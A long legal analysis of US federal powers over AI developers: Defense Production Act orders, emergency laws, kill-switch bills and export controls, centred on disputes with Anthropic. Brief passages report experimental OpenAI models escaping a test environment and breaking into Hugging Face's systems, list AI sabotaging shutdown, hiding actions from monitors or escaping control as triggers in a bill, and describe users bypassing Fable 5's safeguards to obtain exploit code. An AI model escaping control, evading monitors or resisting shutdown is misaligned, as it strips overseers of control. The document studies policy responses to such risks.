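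A company that can't meet the delivery date has to reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage. It may also reject an order on several other grounds, "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If a company refuses, the Pentagon can ask Commerce for help, and Commerce can issue a directive that overrides the refusal. The company can plead hardship but must comply while it waits for an answer. A company with grounds for refusal can therefore gain some time, and Commerce officials have to take responsibility for compelling it.

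### Are usage restrictions "terms of sale"?

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment", but it must not discriminate among its customers. Anthropic could argue that this exception covered its dispute. It had a usage policy, and the Pentagon had originally agreed to the restrictions. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 later gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

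The company's argument is stronger for software than it would be for steel, because a customer who buys access to a model gets permission to use it, and the limits on that permission help define what the customer has bought. Anthropic can also point to the rule that a supplier may not impose different terms on rated orders than on "comparable unrated orders". Under that rule, the Pentagon would have no grounds for complaint if it had to accept the same restrictions as other customers.

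Government lawyers would answer that "terms of sale or payment" means price, credit, delivery and warranty. On Anthropic's reading, a steel mill could refuse every order from the army if it sold to everyone on the condition that nobody made weapons from its steel, and Congress can hardly have wanted that in 1950. They would add that Anthropic's terms are not very regular, since Claude Gov has fewer restrictions than the civilian version.

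Anthropic's argument is probably the stronger one unless Commerce intervenes. Its reading leaves the Act workable, because Commerce can still direct the mill, or the AI company, to fill the order. For the same reason, the exception would not have protected Anthropic for long against an administration whose defence secretary had already threatened it in person. The dispute would have moved from the regulation to the statute, and to whether Congress lets the government change a seller's terms as well as have its own orders filled first.

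### What presidents have ordered and courts have upheld

Presidents have used Title I against unwilling sellers, though rarely. In January 2001, natural-gas suppliers balked at selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy, because they doubted it could pay. President Clinton ordered them to keep selling, relying on the DPA and a natural-gas statute, and President Bush extended the order for about two weeks. The government thus overrode the suppliers' objection to an ordinary term of sale, the buyer's credit. The orders were short-lived, covered a standard commodity, and did not require the suppliers to change their product.

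The best example of an order for a new product is from March 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist manufacturer and never contested the order, which weakens the precedent. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency think the government can make a company accept contracts for things it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker thinks the Act's text does not go that far. He also found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

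Courts have had few chances to settle this. In *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court interpreted nearly identical allocation language from a wartime statute. A fuel-oil dealer in Washington had delivered oil without collecting ration coupons, and officials barred it from receiving more oil to sell. The dealer argued that Congress had not authorised this punishment. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that keeping a scarce material from a dealer who would misuse it was part of distributing it efficiently. The decision supports a broad reading of "upon such conditions", but it concerned a wartime shortage of a product that already existed.

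In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over airliners delivered late during the Vietnam War. The manufacturer had put military work first, often after informal pressure from officials rather than a formal rated order. A federal appeals court held that such pressure could excuse the delay, since everyone knew that officials could issue formal orders if the manufacturer resisted. An AI company that complies with a request backed by the DPA may therefore have a defence if customers sue. Neither case settles whether the government can make a company supply something it has deliberately chosen not to offer, which was the most important question in February.

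### Four orders to an AI company

Suppose the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to double the computing capacity that serves Claude to the military, on the terms of its existing contract. Rozenshtein calls this kind of priority access the Act's "workhorse" and notes that the government already uses it for software and IT services. Anthropic sells the service, so it could not claim the Pentagon wanted something new. It could dispute the delivery date or the quantity. It might also have to slow service for its commercial customers. The same power would cover an order to keep the existing service running. A court would very probably uphold such an order.

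An order for the same model without its contractual restrictions is a much closer case, and Rozenshtein thought this was what the February threat most likely meant. The government would argue that it was only asking for different terms, because Claude has the same weights and capabilities whatever the contract forbids. Officials could place a rated order and have Commerce override any refusal, or allocate the service "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary.

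Anthropic would describe the restrictions as part of the service, and an unrestricted Claude as a product it sells to nobody. It could then rely on the Commerce rule that lets a supplier refuse an order for "a service not performed". That wording helps Anthropic because the parallel Agriculture and Transportation rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, allow refusal only of a service "not capable of being performed". Anthropic is capable of dropping a clause from a contract, so it would lose this argument under either of those rules.

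Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought that the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. There are two reasons to doubt that. First, Commerce's own rules reserve allocation for shortages and tell officials to spread the burden among suppliers, and in February other companies were already agreeing to the Pentagon's terms. Second, the original Act had separate titles for requisitioning property and for controlling prices and wages, both of which Congress let lapse in 1953, so when Congress wanted the government to dictate the terms of a sale, it gave that power separately. Even so, a judge who heard from generals that a contract clause was obstructing operations in an active war might well find that "conditions" covers that clause. The government would have a reasonable chance with this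 order, especially if it asked for the removal of a single clause.

An order to train the refusals out of Claude is harder to defend, because the result would look like a new product that Anthropic would have to make. The government's best textual argument is that section 101 covers any company "capable" of performing a contract, even if it does not already sell the product. Anthropic has already made Claude Gov, so it is capable. The Act also defines services to include the "development" of a critical technology item, and a president can designate a technology as critical with a signature. The government would cite General Motors and its ventilators as well.

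However, the president can compel acceptance only to secure priority over other orders, and a product that does not exist has no other orders to take priority over. Baker wrote that if Congress had meant to make companies accept orders for products they don't ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine also supports this narrower reading. Rozenshtein compares the problem to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those requests because the government was asking the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to ...". But the FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a statute for filling procedural gaps. The DPA is a much better legal basis because Congress passed it to compel production.

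Anthropic would also claim that retraining is compelled speech. It would argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that an order to remove the model's objections to mass surveillance would make the company express values it rejects. Anthropic's best precedent is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with messages she opposed. The government would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court unanimously let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, because hosting a recruiter is conduct and doesn't mean the school endorses him. The government would add that an officer reading Claude's output on a classified network is unlikely to mistake it for Anthropic's opinion.

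*FAIR* fits an order about contract terms quite well, since such an order gives the military access to something that already exists. *303 Creative* fits an order to retrain a model better, because the company has to create something. It is unsettled how far either case applies to a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated some curation by algorithm as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. Unless Congress passes clearer language, a court would probably find that the statute doesn't authorize an order to retrain, and so wouldn't need to decide the First Amendment question.

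An order to hand over the weights raises different problems, because the weights already exist and the company could copy them in an afternoon. The Act defines materials to include products and "technical information" ancillary to their use, and the government could argue that it wants only a licensed copy, which would leave Anthropic with its own. But Anthropic keeps its weights for itself, and Commerce's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold to anyone in the past two years, again unless Commerce directs otherwise. The more basic objection is that Title I governs a company's output, and the weights are more like the factory. The requisition title might have covered them, but it lapsed in 1953, and a court would probably see the order as an attempt to revive the lapsed power. In any case, the government would have to pay for what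 it took.

The government could send the order to the cloud company that stores the weights. This would avoid a confrontation with the developer's engineers, but the legal objection would remain, and encryption might make the order ineffective. The cloud company would have less reason than the developer to fight the order, partly because of how the Act treats companies that obey.

### Obeying and refusing

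A person who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Under the general sentencing statute, the fine for a company can reach $200,000, or twice what it gained or others lost by the offence. The $200,000 would be negligible to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But individuals can be imprisoned, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance, after which refusal becomes contempt. A company that openly relied on one of the regulation's grounds for refusal could fairly argue that it had not disobeyed "wilfully", at least until Commerce issued a directive.

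Section 707 protects companies from liability for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Anthropic had to fill a rated order ahead of its commercial customers, they could not recover damages for the delay. A cloud host that handed over a developer's weights under an order could use the same wording as a defense if the developer sued, though nobody has tested this.

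After manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange settled with Vietnam veterans, two of the companies sought reimbursement from the government because they had made the herbicide under DPA orders. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), holding that section 707 provides immunity but not indemnity. If soldiers or bystanders sued over a failure of an AI system that the military had ordered without restrictions, the developer could invoke section 707 as a defense, but it could not make the government reimburse it if that defense failed.

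All this pushes a company towards obeying first and suing afterwards. Rozenshtein and Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. This approach works tolerably well for an order about contract terms, because a judge can restore the clause, but badly for an order to hand over model weights, because a judge cannot be sure of getting every copy back. The company's lawyers would have a strong case for irreparable harm before the handover, but they would have almost nothing to ask for afterwards.

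Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. By late February, xAI had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and other leading companies had agreed for unclassified work. Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon then turned to a different statute. Pentagon lawyers may have doubted that they could win a DPA case, or officials may have preferred punishing the company to keeping it as a supplier.

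### Orders to report

The government has already used the DPA on AI companies once, to obtain information. Under section 705, in Title VII, the president can demand reports, require companies to keep records, take sworn testimony and inspect "premises or property" as needed to administer the Act. Administering the Act includes studying whether American industry can support the national defence. The penalties match those in Title I.

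President Biden relied on this power in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Companies developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models had to report their training activities, the results of their safety tests, who held the model weights, and the security measures protecting them. Until Commerce settled on a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting these reports, and in January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had started.

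In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make this routine. Each quarter, companies would have reported any training run above the threshold that they planned to conduct in the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than about fifteen companies. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

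Critics, many of them Republicans, called the reporting duty an overreach. They argued that section 705 exists to help the government administer the DPA, which is about production for defence, and that safety tests on a commercial chatbot have little to do with production. But the military now depends on these models, so officials who want to know whether industry can support the national defence have an obvious interest in whether the models work, how secure the weights are and how much computing power supports them. This argument has become more persuasive since 2023, partly because of the Pentagon's own conduct in February. A demand to know where a company stores its weights is easier to tie to defence than a demand for its research on political bias.

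Trump's revocation did not change section 705. Any president could restore the reporting duty with a new order while the Act is in force, and Commerce could survey the same companies without a new order, under its existing rules for industry studies. Congress could make the duty more secure by writing it into a statute that did not depend on a link to defence production or on who was president. As Rozenshtein notes, Biden's order also makes it harder for an AI company to claim that the DPA doesn't cover AI. But it does little to justify an order to supply, because a company that reports on its model keeps control of it.

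Title VII also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives companies that take part a defence under antitrust law. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes how Trump used this provision in 2026 for munitions makers. AI companies could use it to share safety tests or coordinate a slowdown if the government sponsored the agreement, but no company would have to join.

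### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times and has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. A law of December 2025 kept it in force until 30 September 2026, which is why Hegseth could threaten to use it in February 2026. Section 2004 of a later stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the funding law by 90 votes to 6 in August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September.

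If the Act lapses, the government can't issue new rated orders under it. Contracts that companies have already accepted remain binding, because Congress provided that expiry doesn't affect the performance of existing obligations. It is less clear whether those contracts would keep their priority over other orders, since that priority comes from Title I, which would have lapsed. A separate statute preserves liability for violations committed before the lapse. The liability shield and the provision on voluntary agreements have no expiry date. The reporting power in section 705 entitles the president to information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the expiry clause does not list it among the exceptions.

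If the Act lapses, the government can fall back on the draft law and other old statutes. When it lapsed during the build-up to the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush signed an order in January 1991 that let the military keep placing priority orders under those laws. The draft law covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces. That includes ammunition, but a company that sells AI over a network could argue that it supplies neither articles nor materials.

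H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the Act for longer, to 30 September 2031, but would allow the president to use the priorities power only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public-health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service thinks the new conditions could restrict the executive. A rated order to an AI company would have to address a declared emergency, which the February dispute did not obviously involve. But the president declares national emergencies himself, so a determined president could meet the condition in a day. The change might cause more trouble for the Pentagon's routine orders, which currently don't require an emergency.

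The bill would also raise the maximum fine under Title I from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The bill doesn't settle whether the government can compel a company to make a new product, the gap Baker pointed out and the most important one for AI.

In July the House added an extension of the DPA through 2031 to its annual defence policy bill and passed the bill by 216 votes to 212, as Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports. A motion to begin debate on the Senate's version failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and at the end of November the armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text. On 4 December, The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*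 (2026) reported that talks on another stopgap, which would run until late March, were unresolved. That stopgap would have to renew the DPA expressly, as the September one did. H.R. 7688 expires with the present Congress if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and can write their own version.

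## Declared emergencies and orders to halt a system

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting and sharing AI models (Reason, *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). Suppose that another US company has a similar accident, says it has fixed the fault, and keeps selling its current model and training the next one. The president wants the model withdrawn and the training run stopped that evening. The DPA would help him little, since its purpose is to get things produced, though an allocation order could divert the company's computers to other work. He would have to turn to laws Congress wrote for emergencies.

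### How a president declares an emergency

Well over a hundred federal laws grant specific powers for use in a national emergency, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a president activates them. The president declares the emergency, reports it to Congress, publishes the declaration in the Federal Register and names the laws he intends to use. The Act doesn't define an emergency or require him to prove that one exists, so he can complete these steps within hours. The limits that matter to a company are in the individual laws.

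Congress finds it much harder to end an emergency than the president does to declare one. An emergency ends when the president proclaims it over, or on its anniversary if he has not given notice in the previous 90 days that it will continue. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency without his signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overturn executive decisions that way. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

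The National Emergencies Act requires each house to consider a vote every six months on ending an emergency. In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, Congress need not vote, but once a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, the committee has 15 days to report it. Even that is slow for an AI company, since the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted only eighteen days. The Defense Department's *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651* confirms that existing penalties remain in place after an emergency ends, so a vote would not protect a company that had already disobeyed an order. The Cato Institute has proposed that emergencies under IEEPA lapse after 90 days unless Congress approves them.

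### IEEPA: the foreign threat

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the emergency law that presidents use most, mainly for sanctions. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. The president may use IEEPA only against the threat he has declared, and must make a new declaration before using it against a new one.

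The June episode would have met this condition fairly easily, because officials feared that foreign hackers would exploit the flaw in Fable 5. A runaway model in an American data centre would meet it less easily. The president could say that the model had attacked computers abroad, or that a hostile state might capture a copy of it, but the source of the danger would still be an American company's software. An emergency over foreign cyberattacks has been in force since 2015. The president could use it against foreign hackers without a new declaration, but it would be a poor basis for an order about a model that nobody abroad controls.

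Disputing the president's finding that a threat exists may not save a company, since courts have almost never rejected such a finding. Its lawyers would do better to focus on what the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president do about the threat.

### IEEPA: the foreign interest

Under IEEPA, the president can "direct and compel" or prohibit the use of property and dealings in it, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in that property. Many AI companies have foreign shareholders. For example, the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. If their shares gave them an interest in the company's model weights and computers, the president could forbid the company to use either.

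*Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002) is a useful precedent for the government. A federal appeals court refused to lift a freeze on the assets of an Illinois charity that officials suspected of supporting terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned its money outright. The court held that "any interest" includes a beneficial interest, and looked at who could control and use the money rather than who held legal title.

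But the charity had collected that money to spend on foreigners, while an AI company holds its weights for its own business. Company law doesn't treat a shareholder as an owner of the company's assets. The Treasury's sanctions practice also favours the company, because it automatically blocks a company only if one or more sanctioned owners hold at least 50 per cent of it in total. If a single foreign shareholder were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every listed company in the United States. After *Learning Resources*, a court would probably want clearer words from Congress before accepting that.

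Foreign customers give the government a better argument, though for a narrower order. A subscriber in Berlin has a contractual right to use the model, so the president can regulate the company's dealings with him. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some "cloud-based services". In the hypothetical case, the president could forbid the company to serve anyone abroad, which might force it to withdraw the model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. The training run would be harder to halt on this basis, because a subscriber to the current model has no legal interest in one that doesn't exist yet.

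### IEEPA: the exemption for information

IEEPA also limits orders based on foreign customers. It gives the president no authority to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever the format or medium. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, largely because of this exemption. A chatbot that sends a written answer to Berlin also seems to be exporting information. The company Legion Legaltech made that argument in its lawsuit over the June directive, even though the Commerce Department had relied on export-control law, which lacks this exemption. According to Harvard Law Review, IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the directive.

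The government can reply that the Treasury has long applied the exemption only to materials that already exist, such as a finished book or film, whereas a model writes each answer after the question arrives. It can also point out that the exemption leaves out some exports that other laws control for security reasons, which might include code for breaking into computers. This second argument is harder to make because the text on govinfo defines those exports by reference to provisions that Congress repealed in 2018.

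Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on what the model does. A model that answers questions looks like a publisher or a correspondent, but an agent can also run code, move money or operate someone's network, and a judge could hold that the exemption doesn't protect those actions.

If the president used IEEPA, his order would bind the company as soon as officials delivered it. The statute requires him to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report to it immediately, but it doesn't require him to warn the company. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. He could also address the order to the cloud company that hosts the model, which would have little reason to resist, because under IEEPA nobody can be held liable for complying in good faith.

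The company could sue at once under the Administrative Procedure Act, which it mostly cannot use against export controls. It might also cite *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), in which the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours held that the Treasury had needed a warrant to freeze an Oregon charity's assets. That decision would help most if officials froze the company's bank accounts or computers. It would help less against a temporary ban on serving foreign customers, which looks less like a seizure.

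The president would therefore have a fair chance of getting the released model offline for a few weeks, but a poor chance of lawfully stopping the training run.

### Commerce's rules on adversaries' technology

In 2019 President Trump used IEEPA to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American communications and computing technology. The Commerce Department's resulting rules, now in part 791 of its regulations, let it ban or restrict dealings in technology from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction if those dealings pose an undue or unacceptable risk. The adversaries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

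The procedure is slow, with a 180-day limit that the commerce secretary can extend. Commerce investigates, consults other agencies and sends an initial determination to the parties, who have 30 days to dispute the finding or offer safeguards. Commerce then consults the agencies again before it permits the dealings, prohibits them or attaches conditions.

Commerce first used these rules to ban a company's products in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It concluded that the Russian government could exploit Kaspersky's access to customers' computers to collect data, install malicious code or withhold updates. The Justice Department had referred the case in 2021. Even after the final decision, Kaspersky had until 20 July to stop making new sales and until 29 September to stop sending updates to existing customers. Commerce could give customers that time to find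 a replacement because it was dealing with a standing risk rather than an accident in progress.

These rules would be nearly useless against the US company in the hypothetical case. They would cover its product if it had built the model on a Chinese company's open weights, for instance. Officials might also point to Chinese researchers on its staff, because the rules treat a citizen of an adversary country as subject to that country's jurisdiction unless that person is a US citizen or permanent resident. But if employing one such researcher made a model the product of a foreign adversary, most frontier models would qualify, so that reading would be hard to defend in court. The procedure would also be too slow to stop anything that evening.

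### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president separate wartime powers over radio and wire communications. Under the text on govinfo, he can close radio stations, or have the government take them over, after proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, a "public peril or disaster" or another national emergency. Under an old Justice Department memorandum's interpretation, the radio power also lets him block individual messages that threaten national security.

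The wire power matters more for data centres, which mostly communicate by cable. Congress added it in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. It has a narrower trigger, because the president must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". He may then close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or let a federal department use or control it. The section requires just compensation for use or control but has no such provision for closing a facility.

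A serious AI accident is not a threat of war, unless officials suspect that a foreign state caused it. But the president's proclamation triggers the power, and judges would be reluctant to contradict it, especially while American forces were fighting somewhere. The outcome of a court case would therefore probably depend on whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication.

The Act defines wire communication broadly, to include the "facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to a transmission. A data centre receives customers' prompts and returns the model's answers by cable. Elsewhere in section 706, Congress referred only to a "carrier", meaning a company such as a telephone operator. Its use of "any facility" for the wire power therefore suggests that it meant to cover more than carriers.

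The company can reply that its data centre is for computing, and that the cables only connect customers to it. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit held that the communications regulator could not dictate what a television set does with a programme after receiving it, because the transmission was over by then. A model likewise computes its answer after the prompt arrives and before the answer is sent. The argument is even stronger for a training run, which may have no outside users. The government could argue that the chips in a training cluster exchange signals by cable, but that reading would also make every office network in the country a wire station.

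The president could more simply close the network lines into the data centre, which are certainly wire facilities. The order would take effect within hours and cut off the company's customers, along with everyone else who used the building's connections. The training run could continue on the machines inside. If the company also served its model from other sites, he would have to close the lines there too.

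So he could probably interrupt the service if he was willing to proclaim a threat of war in response to an industrial accident. Companies are ordinarily fined no more than $5,000 per offence, which is little for a large company, but individuals face up to a year in prison.

### Bills for an explicit power to halt

None of these three laws clearly authorizes the president to stop a training run, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only voluntary oversight of frontier models, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes. In June the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found that legal basis at least plausible, but argued that Congress should set standards and a process if Washington wants to switch models off.

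The most developed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. The company would carry out the order, and officials would have no switch of their own, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

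The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, sold by companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary could issue an order after a "covered incident", in which a system sabotages an order to shut it down, hides its capabilities or actions from monitors, escapes its operator's control, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could then petition the D.C. Circuit. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

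The bill might not cover either of the events that its sponsors cite. The flaw in Fable 5 let users get around its safeguards, and nobody claimed that the model had escaped control or killed anyone. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents within "structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would reach such a case. The government could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, which seems right, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill. The bill also lists actions such as cutting off users and stopping a system from running, but it does not mention training. In the hypothetical case, an order to withdraw the model would therefore have a much stronger legal basis than an order to stop the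 training run.

Supporters include the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, all of which campaign for tighter control of AI. They argue that no law now guarantees that a developer can stop its own system, and that Congress should settle before a crisis who may order a shutdown. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials would probably misuse the power, and that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave it unclear who decides, what would be shut down and when a shutdown is justified.

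A shutdown can also cause damage. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, observed that June's order hurt cyber defenders who had been using Anthropic's models. The bill partly addresses this by directing the secretary to consider lesser steps, such as slowing a system or moving its users to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further on training by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power would cover the training run in the hypothetical case if officials could show that the danger was still imminent after the company had announced a fix.

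Anthropic prefers to involve a judge in decisions to halt a model. Mehr News' *Anthropic's effort to intervene in AI lawmaking*, a Persian-language report relaying Reuters and Politico, describes a bill that reflects the company's proposals. The Commerce Department would have to ask a court to halt a model, and could do so only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured. No agency could suspend development or use on its own authority. Judges can grant emergency orders within hours, so the process need not be slow, and officials would have to produce evidence before the company lost its customers. But the thresholds are high, and early in an accident officials may not be able to show how bad it will become.

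Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a bill requiring AI systems to have an off switch that only the companies would control. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to advance it, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that checks prescriptions. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies breaking the ban might have to surrender their technology for destruction. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the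 bill.

President Trump has dismissed the industry's calls for regulation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation. At the end of November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends in January. He will then join the Democratic leadership that sets the House's agenda, but a new bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

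## Export controls on weights, chips and staff

The Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 against Anthropic in June 2026. The Act is the permanent law on "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the government can use it without declaring an emergency. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover sending an item abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and deemed exports inside the United States. Most exports need no licence, so a company's exposure depends on how easily BIS can impose controls on its product.

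### Lists, end uses and letters

To control an item, BIS ordinarily publishes a rule adding it to the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and shows which destinations require a licence. BIS can also control an end use. For example, an exporter who knows that an item is going to a Chinese military-intelligence agency needs a licence whether or not the item is on the list.

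BIS can restrict a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect when the letter arrives, without public rulemaking. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. In August 2022, BIS sent one to Nvidia about its A100 and H100 chips, and it wrote the restrictions into public rules about six weeks later.

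Legally, the company can still export if it obtains a licence. Under a 1995 executive order, the agencies normally have 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. If an AI company loses all its foreign customers while it waits, the licence requirement has almost the same effect as a ban.

### Model weights, on the list and off it

BIS first put export controls on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips, added entry 4E091 for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting order. The entry excluded models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models weaker than the best downloadable ones. A US developer would have needed a licence or an exception to install its own model in many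 foreign data centres.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091.

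No entry on the export control list names model weights today. A developer can send them to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or forbidden end users, and BIS can still restrict a particular model by letter. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download mostly fall outside the regulations, so the remaining controls mainly affect companies that keep their weights private. The industry disliked the 2025 rule, but the rule gave developers a number they could use to tell in advance whether a model was covered.

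### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic had no such warning when Commerce suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter. After Bloomberg published it, Harvard Law Review pointed out that its citations fitted its contents badly. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he required a licence for foreign nationals everywhere. He did not explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind. He also cited the Act's section on emerging technologies.

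The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it turned Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read and repair code, and that this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any trick. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way around them.

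By 30 June, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Anthropic was saying that Amazon's researchers had also got the model, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first account had omitted this. The exploit code makes the government's alarm easier to understand, but it does not explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work, as Anthropic claimed.

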